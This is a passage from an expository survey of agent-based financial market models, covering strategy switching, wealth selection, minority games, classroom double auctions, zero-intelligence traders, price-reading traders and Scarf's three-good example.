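This explanation does not apply if research is free. Yet Brock and Hommes proved that all three rules earn the same on average over the four-period cycle of optimism and pessimism. A lone trader who stuck to any one of them would make 0.04 per period. The optimist owns nothing while the price is high, buys when it is low and sells when it recovers. The pessimist does the reverse with short positions, and the fundamentalist does half of each. Hommes and Wagener conclude that Friedman's argument is "in general not valid".

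The traders who move the price in this example do worse than any of these three. They all switch at once, so they all have the same forecast and nobody will take the other side of a trade. They therefore hold no shares and earn only the safe return. This slightly supports Friedman, since sticking to a rule would pay better than chasing the latest profit. But it doesn't support fundamental value in particular, because sticking to optimism would pay just as well.

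In other cases fundamentalists do outperform the other traders. Hommes and Wagener tracked accumulated wealth in a version of the four-type market with β = 180, slightly stronger pure trend followers and random shocks. Fundamentalists lost a limited amount during bubbles and made large profits when the bubbles burst, so their wealth grew while the other types' wealth shrank. The bubbles continued anyway, because traders in this model choose a strategy by its profit in the last period, and during a bubble trend following earns more. Hommes and Wagener add that real fundamentalists may be unable to borrow enough to hold their positions until the bubble bursts.

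They then added a fifth strategy, which copies whichever rule has just earned the most but returns to fundamentalism when the price is more than 0.5 away from fundamental value. It accumulated more wealth than any other and made the swings somewhat smaller. Riding a bubble and leaving in time can be more profitable than opposing it from the start, but it is risky and requires a good estimate of fundamental value and knowledge of how the other rules are performing.

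Friedman's conclusion that speculation must stabilise prices also depends on what moves them. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist gives an example in which shocks to money supply growth persist, and speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. When the shocks are temporary, speculators buy currencies that are briefly weak, and Friedman's conclusion holds.

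### When wealth moves between strategies

Brock and Hommes's model is arguably an unfair test of Friedman's argument, because its traders never run out of money. A trader who has lost a fortune influences the next price as much as one who has made a fortune. In *Behavioural Biases and Evolutionary Dynamics in an Agent-Based Financial Market*, Wang (2014) calls switching between rules "active learning" and the growth of wealth in successful strategies "passive learning". Friedman's argument requires only passive learning.

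Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market where each strategy keeps its own money and reinvests its profits. Value investors, who play the part of fundamentalists, buy a stock when it is below their estimate of its value. Trend followers buy when it has been rising. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random, with a slight preference for cheap stock. The wealth of a strategy grows or shrinks with its return:

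W(t+1) = W(t)·(1 + return)

The researchers compare wealth to the population of a species, a comparison that goes back to Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution*. That paper also describes a food web of strategies that profit from one another. When the simulated market is near balance, value investors profit from the presence of noise traders, and trend followers profit from the presence of value investors.

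On average, wealth moves from most starting points towards a balance where all three strategies earn 2.05% a year. Noise traders then hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. A strategy's return depends on how much money is invested in it, so trend following becomes more profitable when trend followers lose wealth, which keeps them from being driven out. Near the balance, one more percentage point of wealth in trend following lowers trend followers' annual return by about 0.19 percentage points and raises value investors' return by about 0.22.

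The effects change sign at other distributions of wealth. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, more money in trend following lowers value investors' returns, while more money in value investing still raises trend followers' returns. Trend followers, who destabilise the price, then take money from value investors, who stabilise it, which is the opposite of what Friedman expected.

The balance is also a poor guide to the market's state at any given time, since the strategies' shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from it after 200 simulated years. Scholl and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling skill from luck. A strategy whose annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) is 0.1 higher than another's needs about (2/0.1)² = 400 years to show its superiority at two standard deviations. Multiplying the speed at which money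 moved after a profit by factors from 0.1 to 3 left the approach to the long-run pattern about as slow. Changing the amount of noise trading had a substantial effect. Selection by wealth may therefore work in principle but be too slow to matter within a human lifetime.

These shifts in wealth affect the price. In one run of 200 years, the three strategies' wealth explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. Volatility was higher when trend followers had more wealth and lower when value investors did. The worst episodes came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich.

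Two features of the model favour the trend followers. Its dividends tend slightly to keep moving in the same direction, a pattern that value investors ignore and trend followers can exploit. Scholl and colleagues also chose the parameters partly so that each strategy would be profitable at some distribution of wealth. The simulation therefore shows that trend followers can survive selection by wealth, but provides little evidence of how often they do in real markets.

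In *An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets*, Patzelt and Pawelzik (2013) built a small model in which successful strategies gain influence over the price. This removes predictable price changes, as the theory of efficient markets would suggest, but the market becomes extremely sensitive as it approaches perfect balance, and large price movements follow.

### Which learners survive

The strategies in Scholl and colleagues' market are fixed, whereas Friedman's better-informed speculators might keep learning. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, proved which kinds of learners keep their share of wealth in the long run. In their market, a random state determines what each asset pays in each period. The probabilities of the states are fixed, but the agents do not know them. Agents divide their wealth among the assets and try to make it grow as fast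 as possible.

The proofs rely on regret, which is the logarithm of the wealth an agent would have had under the best fixed division of wealth, chosen with hindsight, minus the logarithm of its actual wealth. An agent survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. Because regret is measured in logarithms, an agent whose regret exceeds a competitor's by ln T after T periods has 1/T of that competitor's wealth if they started equal, or a thousandth after 1,000 periods.

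This standard is much stricter than the usual one in computer science, where a learner is considered successful if its regret per period goes to zero, as it does when total regret grows like ln T. Easley and colleagues show that a learner whose regret grows like ln T still vanishes from the market when competing with a Bayesian who starts from a finite list of possible models that includes the true one. The Bayesian shifts belief towards the models that have predicted best, and its expected regret never exceeds a constant. If two learners both have regret that grows like ln T, the one with the larger multiple of ln T almost surely vanishes.

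So far this supports Friedman, since the better-informed trader ends up with all the wealth. But the Bayesian loses this advantage if the true model is not on the list. Its regret then grows in proportion to time, however close the best model on the list is to the true one, and any no-regret learner drives it out of the market. The same happens if the Bayesian knows the true model but makes small random errors in weighing new data against old beliefs. A single change in the probabilities can also cause large losses, because a Bayesian who has nearly ruled out a model takes a long time to believe in it again. Easley and colleagues propose keeping the weight on every model from becoming too small. Regret then stays constant if the probabilities do not change and grows only logarithmically if they do.

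These results apply better to markets where traders are learning about something fixed than to bubbles. In Easley and colleagues' market, other traders affect an asset's price but not its payoff. In Brock and Hommes's, a share's return includes next period's price, which depends on the rules other traders use then. A trader could therefore know the fundamental value exactly and still lose money while the others follow the trend.

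## Speculators who profit by trading against the majority

In a stock market, a forecast that many traders share tends to come true, but in other competitions a shared forecast makes itself wrong, and agents do best by choosing what most others do not. Physicists study such competitions with a simple model called the minority game, much of which they can solve exactly. Its agents favor whatever has worked before, and this removes the predictable patterns in the outcomes. The largest swings tend to come when almost no predictable pattern is left.

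### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stays home. If everyone expects 40, all 100 go, and if everyone expects 80, nobody does. People who all reason in the same way will therefore all be wrong, which is an extreme form of the farmers' negative feedback.

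Arthur gave each simulated person a handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Each person tracked how accurate their rules had been and followed the most accurate one. Attendance never settled, but it averaged 60 in every experiment. Regular cycles disappeared because people who used them to predict a crowd stayed at home. On average, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 visitors and 60% predicted fewer, although the rules in use kept changing.

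In *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) attribute the average of 60 to the unbiased set of rules that Arthur assigned, and note that other sets can do worse. The average is a poor measure of how well people share the bar, since 20 visitors one week and 100 the next also average 60. Later work has therefore concentrated on fluctuations in attendance.

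### The minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to a simple game in which an odd number N of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win a point. If the sides are buying and selling, the idea is that sellers get a good price when most agents want to buy, and buyers get one when most want to sell.

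The agents see only which side won in each of the last M rounds. There are 2^M possible records, or information states. A strategy, which serves as a behavioural mode here, is a fixed table that gives a choice for every state. With M = 3 the table has 8 rows, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible strategies. Each agent receives a few of them at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, each strategy that would have picked the winning side gains a point, whether or not the agent used it. The agent then uses its highest-scoring strategy. In terms of the earlier models, memory w is 1 and the intensity of choice β is infinite.

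Take five agents who remember only the last round. There are then two information states and four strategies: always buy, always sell, repeat the side that won last, or switch to the side that lost last. Suppose the agents hold these pairs:

1. always buy, always sell
2. repeat, switch
3. always sell, repeat
4. switch, always buy
5. always buy, switch

Each agent starts with the first of its two strategies and switches only when the other has a higher score. In the round before the first, buying was the winning choice.

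| Round | Buyers | Sellers | Winning side | Scores afterwards: buy, sell, repeat, switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Selling | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Selling | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Selling | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Buying | 1, 3, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | Buying | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | Buying | 3, 3, 4, 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | Selling | 3, 4, 4, 3 |

Selling wins three times in a row. By round 5, four of the five agents are selling, so the only buyer wins. After buying wins three times, three agents switch to strategies that prescribe buying. In round 7, they lose to the one agent who is still selling.

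Every strategy scores 3 or 4 over the seven rounds, but the agents win only 2.2 rounds each on average, and none does better than the worse of its two strategies. The scores are misleading because they ignore an agent's own effect on the result. In round 1 "always sell" gains a point, but if agent 1 had used it, the sellers would have been the majority and lost. This effect is large among five agents and small among a thousand, but it matters in both cases.

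### The phase change

In Challet and Zhang's simulations with 1,001 agents, the numbers on the two sides fluctuated less when the agents could remember more rounds. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found that the behaviour depends mainly on the ratio of information states to agents:

α = 2^M / N

Volatility in this game means the variance of the imbalance, which is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. If all agents tossed coins, volatility would equal N, the number of agents. With 101 agents and two strategies each, volatility was far above this level when memory was short. It was lowest at M = 6, where α is about 0.63 and the agents did better than coin-tossers. For longer memories, it rose slowly back towards the coin-tossing level.

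Agents can also predict more on one side of the minimum than on the other. When there are few agents for the number of states, the record gives some information about which side will win next, and some agents win more than half of their rounds. When there are many agents for few states, buying and selling win equally often after every record of length M, so no agent wins more than half of its rounds in the long run. The outcomes are still not random, because with M = 4, Savit and colleagues could partly predict the next winner from the last five rounds, but the agents could see only the last four.

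The crowded market is therefore efficient in the sense that its agents have nothing left to exploit, but it is by far the more volatile. To see why, suppose that 1,001 agents meet a particular record for the first time. They have no reason to prefer either side, so the number of buyers is typically within about 16 of half. If buying wins, every strategy that buys after this record gains a point. The next time the record occurs, an agent sells only if both of its strategies sell, which is true of about a quarter of the agents. The other 750 or so buy and lose. The strategies that sell then gain a point, which levels the scores, so the agents split nearly evenly the third time. The imbalance after each record therefore alternates between small and very large.

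The threshold comes from counting equations. For the market to be unpredictable, buyers and sellers must balance on average in each of the 2^M information states, which gives 2^M conditions. The agents can meet these conditions only by adjusting N quantities, namely how often each agent uses one strategy or the other. This suggests a threshold at α = 1, but an agent can't use a strategy more than 100% of the time. Near the threshold, many agents have one strategy that is always better, so they never switch. Chakraborti and colleagues give the exact threshold for a very large game as α = 0.3374, or about three agents per state. Two thirds of the agents then stick to one strategy, and the remaining third are just numerous enough to satisfy the conditions. With still more agents, the market can balance on average in many ways, which leaves the agents free to crowd together from round to round.

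A high β causes instability here, as it did among the farmers and stock traders. In a simpler version without any record, each agent chooses directly between buying, with score U, and selling, with score −U. Each round, U falls by the imbalance divided by N. If all agents have the same small U, the softmax rule makes the imbalance per agent about βU, so the next score is (1 − β)·U. When β exceeds 2, the multiplier 1 − β is below −1, and the agents overreact to chance imbalances and crowd onto the same side. In the full game, β does not change the threshold and has no effect when there are few agents. In the crowded market, a lower β reduces volatility, and as β approaches zero, volatility stays below the coin-tossing level at every α.

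Chakraborti and colleagues report that crowding also disappears if agents allow even slightly for their own effect on the result, however many agents there are. If they allow for it fully, every agent settles on a single strategy and the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. So agents can avoid the large swings without knowing one another's strategies, but they have to correct a small bias in their own scores.

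### Producers and speculators who can stay out

Speculators would have little reason to play this game, and those who could leave would do so. If each agent's payoff is the imbalance it trades against, the agents' payoffs add up to minus the square of the imbalance, so the total is never positive.

Zhang argues in *Why Financial Markets Will Remain Marginally Inefficient* that the speculators' profits come from producers, who trade to serve a business outside the market, such as an exporter who has to change foreign earnings into local currency every month. Producers follow a fixed strategy and accept a small loss because their main profits come from that outside business. Their regular trades make the market predictable, and speculators who exploit this give the producers someone to trade with.

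Suppose that in one information state 60 producers buy and 40 sell. The first speculator to sell in that state trades against a surplus of 20 buyers. Once ten speculators are selling, the surplus is 10, and once twenty are selling, the pattern is gone. The full model is more complicated because a strategy covers all information states, so a speculator who sells profitably in one may trade at a loss in another. In a simulation Zhang reports, a market of 200 speculators starts out unpredictable. It becomes more predictable as 200 producers join, then less so as more speculators arrive, until it is unpredictable again. Zhang expects real markets to stay slightly predictable, because the last profits are too uncertain to justify the risk.

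Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, added the option to stay out. The simplest version, which Challet and Marsili, in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model of stock market*, solved exactly, gives each speculator one strategy with the score

U(t+1) = U(t) − a·A − ε

where a is +1 if the strategy buys and −1 if it sells, A is the imbalance, and ε is the gain per round that a speculator demands for taking part. The speculator trades while the score is positive. The price rises or falls with A. If there is one producer per information state, the speculators have used up almost the whole pattern once there are about 4.15 of them per state. If ε is positive, further speculators mostly watch from outside, and the number trading levels off.

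That number is steady only on average. Challet and colleagues simulated a market with 30 speculators for every producer and found repeated crashes. Right after a crash, nobody speculates, so the producers' pattern goes unexploited. Speculators' scores then recover, and they return a few at a time. Their number fluctuates more and more until a large group enters at once and causes a violent price movement. The resulting losses drive speculators out, and the cycle repeats. Because buying and selling are symmetric in the model, sudden price jumps are as common as crashes.

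Challet and Marsili explain the extreme moves by comparing signal with noise. A speculator's score changes partly because of the producers' pattern, which is the signal, and partly because of chance imbalances, which are the noise. While the pattern is strong, it dominates the scores and keeps unsuitable strategies out of the market. When little of it is left, the scores mostly follow the chance imbalances, and many speculators enter or leave together. This makes the next imbalances larger, and they move the scores even more.

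In simulations with a small ε, price changes were normally distributed when there were few speculators. With 20 speculators per state, the chance of a move larger than x fell roughly as x to the power −2.8, close to the −3 that Challet and Marsili take as typical of real markets. With 200 per state, the power was −1.4, which makes extreme moves far more common. A higher ε makes them rarer, and Chakraborti and colleagues report that a tax on trades does too.

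This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, in this version, the extreme moves disappear when the market is large enough. The range of conditions that produces them shrinks with the fourth root of the number of agents, so a market 16 times as large has a range half as wide. Second, the extreme moves disappear if speculators allow even approximately for their own effect on the price. Large investors in real markets certainly try to do this, though probably not perfectly.

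It is also doubtful whether the minority game describes speculation at all. The game rewards an agent immediately for selling when most others buy, but a real speculator who sells at a high price gains only if the price later falls. Some researchers have instead rewarded each trade according to the next round's imbalance between buyers and sellers. Chakraborti and colleagues note that such agents, left to themselves, tend to behave as if they were rewarded for joining the majority, much like trend followers. In one interpretation they discuss, traders who expect price movements to reverse play a minority game, and those who expect them to continue play a majority game. Chakraborti and colleagues still consider the minority game the right basic model of how speculators remove predictability.

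### Wealth as a learning rule

The model of Patzelt and Pawelzik largely avoids this objection, because its speculators profit only by selling at a higher price than they paid. None of them learns, since each keeps one fixed strategy and only its wealth changes.

Every agent starts with one unit of money and one share. In each step all agents see one of D information states, and each agent's strategy, drawn at random at the start, determines whether it buys or sells in that state. A buyer offers a fraction γ of its money, and a seller offers the same fraction of its shares. All trades take place at one price:

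price = total money offered / total shares offered

There may also be a few producers, whose holdings stay constant however they trade.

A small example shows how wealth affects the price. Suppose γ is 0.1 and two states alternate. Three agents buy in the first state and sell in the second, and two agents do the opposite. In the first state the buyers offer 0.3 of money for 0.2 shares, so the price is 1.50. In the second state the price is 0.72. The three agents, having bought high and sold low, now each have 0.98 of money and 0.96 shares. The other two each have about 1.04 of money and 1.06 shares. When the two states recur, the minority has more to trade with and the prices are 1.38 and 0.76. The gap between the two prices keeps narrowing as wealth moves from the majority to the minority.

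*Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2012) shows that this holds generally when there are many agents and γ is small. On average, trading changes the agents' holdings in the direction that reduces the squared price change. This resembles gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks through small adjustments that each reduce the error. The market as a whole therefore learns to remove predictable price changes, with γ as its learning rate, even though no agent aims to do this or is able to learn.

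For the market to remove these changes completely, some distribution of wealth must give the same price in all D states. The threshold is again a matter of counting. An agent's holdings cannot be negative, so its strategy can push the price in a given state only one way, and cancelling every possible push takes about two speculators per state. The threshold is therefore

D / number of speculators = 1/2

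When the number of speculators exceeds this threshold and there are no producers, the price stops moving. The agents keep trading and their holdings keep changing, but Patzelt and Pawelzik prove that these trades no longer affect the price. If there are a few producers, the price still moves slightly. Speculators earn the most from producers near the threshold, where wealth is also most unequal among the speculators.

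### Calm with outside news, jumps with past prices

Patzelt and Pawelzik ran the model with two kinds of information. In one, an outside process draws the state at random in each step, with all states equally likely. In the other, the state is the pattern of the last K price rises and falls, so there are D = 2^K states. With K = 2, the four states are up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down.

A market with 1,024 speculators, 512 states and no producers is exactly at the threshold. When speculators in this market received outside information, the initial fluctuations died down to a narrow band of normally distributed price changes. When the information came from past prices instead, the average price change also shrank, but the largest changes shrank much less.

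The difference comes from how often each state occurs. When information comes from outside the market, all states keep recurring, and the distribution of wealth adapts to all of them. When the price generates its own information, a few patterns may recur for a long time while others do not appear at all. Wealth adapts to the recurring patterns, and the price becomes almost constant. But the next state depends on whether the price rose or fell, however slightly. Once the predictable changes are gone, a tiny overshoot or a bit of noise can decide the direction and produce a pattern that has not occurred for a long time. The distribution of wealth is not balanced for that pattern, so the price may jump. The jump creates more unfamiliar patterns, and the market has to adapt again.

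At γ = 0.01 the price visibly follows this sequence, moving towards one temporary resting level after another. At higher γ the price looks random, but the distribution of price changes is much the same over a wide range of γ. The more the average price change shrank during a run, the more extreme the remaining large moves were compared with the rest.

Patzelt and Pawelzik also checked the explanation more directly and found that the price changed more when the current state had not occurred for a long time. The same relation appeared when they went back to outside information but made some states much rarer than others. So rare states are enough to produce large moves, wherever the information comes from. Information from past prices matters because it makes some states rare without any outside cause. When they mixed the two kinds of information, the extreme moves remained as long as past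 prices supplied most of it.

About 30,000 steps of the model were compared with daily changes in the Dow Jones index since 1900, with each series scaled by its own standard deviation. When the information came from past prices, the frequency of large moves in the model agreed well with the Dow Jones. Large moves also came in clusters, and in both series the size of one day's change remained correlated with the size of changes more than two years later. With outside information, the model had neither property. Because of the scaling, the comparison covers the shape of the distribution but not the size of the price movements.

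### One mechanism or two

Patzelt and Pawelzik argue that this instability differs from that of the minority game. In the minority game, large fluctuations occur when agents fail to coordinate and too many with similar strategies crowd onto one side. This raises the average fluctuation, whether the information comes from outside or from the record. In Patzelt and Pawelzik's model, the average fluctuation falls, and extreme moves occur because the market has adapted so well to recent conditions. They add that success in their model depends on price changes over several steps rather than on the imbalance in a single round.

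The distinction is convincing for the original minority game but less so for later versions. Galla and Zhang (2009), in *Minority games, evolving capitals and replicator dynamics*, had already studied a minority game in which each speculator has one strategy and trades a fixed fraction of its wealth. Half of the speculators eventually go bankrupt, and the rest can remove all predictability once there are two speculators, counting bankrupt ones, for every information state, which is the same threshold of 1/2. But in their simulations extreme price changes appeared near and beyond the threshold even though the information came from outside the market and all states were equally likely. Extreme moves therefore do not always require information from past prices. In Patzelt and Pawelzik's model, as in this game and the one in which speculators can stay out, the market becomes very sensitive once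 speculators have removed the predictable pattern.

Patzelt and Pawelzik conclude that this instability is one of the main causes of large jumps in real prices. The Dow Jones comparison is weak support for such a strong claim, since the models of Challet and his colleagues can produce similar statistics by other means. As Patzelt and Pawelzik acknowledge, empirical confirmation would require identifying the information states that traders in a particular market respond to, then checking whether prices jump when a state returns after a long absence. They also note that the model fits the data best when its speculators earn the most, and suggest that real traders seek out such markets. The model has only one market, so it cannot be used to test this suggestion.

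Experiments with people give some support to the general idea that a market can become unstable by becoming efficient. *Instability and Information* (Patzelt, 2014) reports group experiments with a simplified trading game, called the seesaw game, in which removing predictable short-term price changes led to bubbles. The experiments do not show that unfamiliar patterns cause the jumps in real share prices.

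## Traders with little information: when simple rules find the equilibrium price

In some markets, traders who know almost nothing about one another still find the equilibrium price. The clearest cases are auctions for ordinary goods, where each trader needs to know only what the good is worth to them. Equilibrium is harder to reach when traders must infer from the price what others know, or when they must agree on several prices at once.

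### Smith's classroom auctions

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could call out an offer to buy or sell, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction, because both sides quote prices. Trading then started again with the same cards.

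In the first test, eleven buyers held cards with values from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers held cards covering the same range. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades, but nothing forces the traders to this point. Smith notes that every buyer could instead trade with the seller whose card shows the same amount. Nobody would gain anything from those eleven trades, whereas the six equilibrium trades produce a total gain of $7.50.

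The average price was $1.80 in the first period and within three cents of $2.00 from the third period on. The standard deviation of prices around equilibrium fell from 11.8% of the equilibrium price to 3.5% over five periods. Prices tended strongly towards equilibrium in eight of Smith's ten tests.

Learning mattered most when supply and demand were lopsided. In one test, every seller would have accepted $4.00, but strong demand put the equilibrium at $10.75. The average price rose from $5.29 in the first period to $7.17, $9.06 and finally $10.90. Smith's account of a similar test suggests that prices rose because sellers who had settled for a low price saw others get more later in the same period and learned they could hold out for more.

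When all the sellers had the same card, $3.10, the price settled about 20 cents too high. Smith then repeated the test with real money, and by the third period every trade was at exactly $3.10. Convergence was poorest in the test where only sellers could quote prices. Buyers who had overpaid in the first period refused high offers afterwards, and prices stayed below equilibrium until Smith let buyers make offers as well.

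### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people with "zero-intelligence" programs that quote prices at random and do not learn or look for the best deal. Ladley's review of such models describes markets of 12 traders, with graduate business students for comparison. The only restriction on the programs is that a buyer cannot bid more than the good is worth to it and a seller cannot ask less than its cost. This was enough to raise efficiency, the gains from trade as a share of the largest possible gains, to nearly 100%.

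Smith's first test helps explain this result. If bids are equally likely anywhere between zero and the amount on the card, the $3.25 buyer bids above $2.00 about 38% of the time, the $2.25 buyer 11% of the time and the $1.75 buyer never. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade early. Mistakes also reduce the total gain only slightly, because traders who wrongly get a deal usually have card amounts close to those of the traders they displace. If the $1.75 buyer takes the place of the $2.25 buyer, the total gain falls by 50 cents, or 7%.

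Trading can be highly efficient even when the price has not settled. As the traders with the most to gain leave, the remaining cards lie closer to $2.00 and the range of possible prices narrows, but the next period starts with the full range again. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, report that the standard deviation of prices within a period had a median of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Programs with a simple learning rule came close to people, with a median of 1.74. They estimated from past quotes how likely a price was to be accepted, then chose the quote with the highest expected profit.

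The average price can also be wrong. Suppose a buyer and a seller each draw a random quote and trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask, at whichever quote came first. Their average price is halfway between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. For the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller, this is $2.00, the equilibrium price, because supply and demand mirror each other. When they don't, the errors no longer cancel. If all sellers have a cost of $3.10, a buyer with a value of $3.70 pays $3.40 on average, and no trade below $3.10 can offset this. Smith's paid traders learned to trade at $3.10, but random buyers would keep overpaying however long the market ran.

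Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that the auction's rules produce the efficiency. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they do not have, but does not know what the good is worth to them and has no reason to stop them from overpaying. The restriction against trading at a loss is therefore part of the traders' own behavior, and random traders without it are not efficient. This objection seems right, although refusing a loss takes far less skill than finding the best price.

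*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated Gode and Sunder's simulation and found that the result depends on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. In Gode and Sunder's auction, a trader whose quote fails can keep drawing new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* does not allow this, and refusing losses is then no longer enough to make the market efficient. The double auction still does better than the other trading procedures in that study, but learning now improves efficiency sharply.

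Random traders reproduce some oddities of human markets. For example, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but in the laboratory it does. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that their random traders account for many, though not all, of these effects. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, draws the more limited conclusion that only some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence. In the double auction, intelligence seems to matter mostly for whether the price settles at equilibrium, and less for efficiency.

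### Reading information from the price

Smith's traders knew what the good was worth to them, but the value of a share depends on news that may be scattered among many people, so its price also carries information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the resulting paradox in 1980. If the price reflected everything informed traders knew, nobody would pay to collect information, because anyone could read it from the price for free. But if nobody collected information, the price would contain none, and collecting it would be profitable again. The farmers who stopped buying a forecast once prices were steady faced a similar problem.

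*Divergent behavior in markets with idiosyncratic private information* (Goldbaum, 2016) shows that the paradox can arise even when information is free. In the model, each trader sees past prices and dividends and gets a private, noisy signal of the next dividend. "Signal users" base their forecast on this signal and the latest dividend. "Price readers" ignore their signal and infer the next dividend from the current price. Nobody can see how many traders are in each group.

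Suppose the next dividend will be 1 higher than traders would expect from public information. With Goldbaum's numbers, an accurate price would rise by 1.92. Each signal user gives the signal only half weight because they know it is unreliable. Averaging across many traders removes the noise in the signals but not the effect of this half weighting, so a market of signal users raises the price by only 0.96. A price reader who understands this will infer that the news justifies twice that rise and buy, which brings the total rise closer to 1.92.

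When there are more price readers, the price already contains more of the news, so they should add less to it. How much they should add depends on the share of signal users, which they cannot see. They estimate this share from the past relation between prices and payoffs and update the estimate every period.

The table applies Goldbaum's formulas to price readers who learned in a market with 75% signal users. It shows how much of the correct price change occurs if that share then changes, assuming traders' estimates of risk in the last column stay the same.

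| Share of signal users | Price readers know the share | Price readers still assume 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 118% |
| 50% | 82% | 375% |
| 46% | 84% | no workable price |

When price readers interpret the price correctly, it becomes more accurate as their number grows. When they overestimate the share of signal users, they mistake one another's purchases for good news and buy more. At 46%, a higher price increases total demand, so the market cannot balance. Goldbaum (2013) contrasts this with the trend followers in Brock and Hommes's model, whose rule is destabilising in itself, in an earlier version titled *Learning and Adaptation as a Source of Market Failure*. Price reading does harm only when traders misjudge the mix of signal users and price readers, and past data may have supported their estimate until then.

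### Why the market may never rest

If the share of signal users stayed fixed, price readers who started near the correct estimate would learn it. But traders also switch groups according to profit. Goldbaum proves that price readers who interpret the price correctly earn more on average than signal users, whatever the share of each. Under a replicator rule, traders keep moving to the more profitable group, so the market can settle only when both groups earn the same. The share of signal users therefore keeps falling, but it cannot settle at zero, because the price would then contain no private information and signals would become profitable again.

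Under the softmax rule, the market does have an equilibrium. The rule keeps some traders in the less profitable group, so each group's share of traders can stay constant while profits differ. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on how traders respond to profit, even with the same asset and information.

Goldbaum illustrates this with six simulations that use the same series of dividends and start with 75% signal users. With the softmax rule and a long memory, the market settled at about 36% signal users after early bursts of mispricing. With slow replicator switching and a long memory, the share fell steadily towards zero and the price readers' estimate stayed close to the correct one. But the pricing errors did not shrink. They came in clusters, probably because the market can withstand only smaller mistakes when there are fewer signal users.

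Faster switching made the share oscillate but caused no major mispricing. The share changed in small steps, and the price readers noticed their losses before their estimate was badly wrong. Large errors appeared when traders judged the groups by the latest profit alone. The share then made large jumps above and below an average of 39%, and a sudden drop could leave the price readers with a badly outdated estimate. These errors did not fade with experience, because the traders' short memory kept causing new jumps.

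When price readers instead gave extra weight to recent data in their estimate, long periods of nearly accurate prices ended in bursts of mispricing. Signal users made large profits during each burst, so traders switched back to using the signal. Small profits from price reading then slowly drew traders away from the signal again. In the sixth simulation, price readers also had to estimate how to use the public dividend, and errors became more volatile and more clustered.

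More sophisticated traders can help or harm the market. Price readers who allow for the error in their own estimate take smaller positions, so the market can withstand larger mistakes. But if signal users try to exploit the price readers' mistakes, up to three prices can clear the market. These results come from a model, and Goldbaum does not test them on real prices.

### Scarf's three goods

With several goods, the price of one affects the demand for the others. In the standard theory, an imaginary auctioneer raises the price of any good in short supply and lowers the price of any good in surplus, and nobody trades until all markets balance. Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that this procedure may never reach equilibrium, even when only one exists.

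In his example there are three types of people, each owning one unit of a different good. Owners of good 1 want equal amounts of goods 1 and 2, owners of good 2 want equal amounts of goods 2 and 3, and owners of good 3 want equal amounts of goods 3 and 1. In equilibrium all three prices are equal. Suppose good 1 costs 1.1 and the others cost 1. Owners of good 1 are richer and buy more of it, while owners of good 3 buy less, so total demand for good 1 still equals the one unit available and the auctioneer doesn't lower its price. Demand is 1.02 units for good 2 and 0.98 for good 3, so the auctioneer raises the price of good 2 and lowers that of good 3. Good 2 becomes the most expensive, then good 3, then good 1 again, and prices circle the equilibrium without getting any closer.

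*Agent-Based Modeling of a Non-Tâtonnement Process for the Scarf Economy* (Chen, Chie and colleagues) replaces the auctioneer with 270 agents who barter in random pairs. Each agent has its own idea of fair prices and accepts exchanges that seem fair at those prices. The price of good 3 is fixed at 1, and the equilibrium prices of the other two goods are also 1. At the end of each day, agents revise their prices in one of two ways. An innovator learns from its own trades, raising its price for a good it could not get enough of and lowering its price for its own good if some is unsold. An imitator meets another agent at random and copies its prices if that agent did better.

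Neither innovation nor imitation was reliable alone. With innovators only, prices kept rising, because agents who cannot sell all of their good 3 cannot lower its price and can only raise the prices of the other two. Imitators always came to agree on a price, but not always the right one. When their initial prices lay between 0.5 and 1.5, they settled close to 1, but when the range was 0 to 5, they settled at about 1.3. Fixed mixtures of innovators and imitators also failed, including one with 70% innovators.

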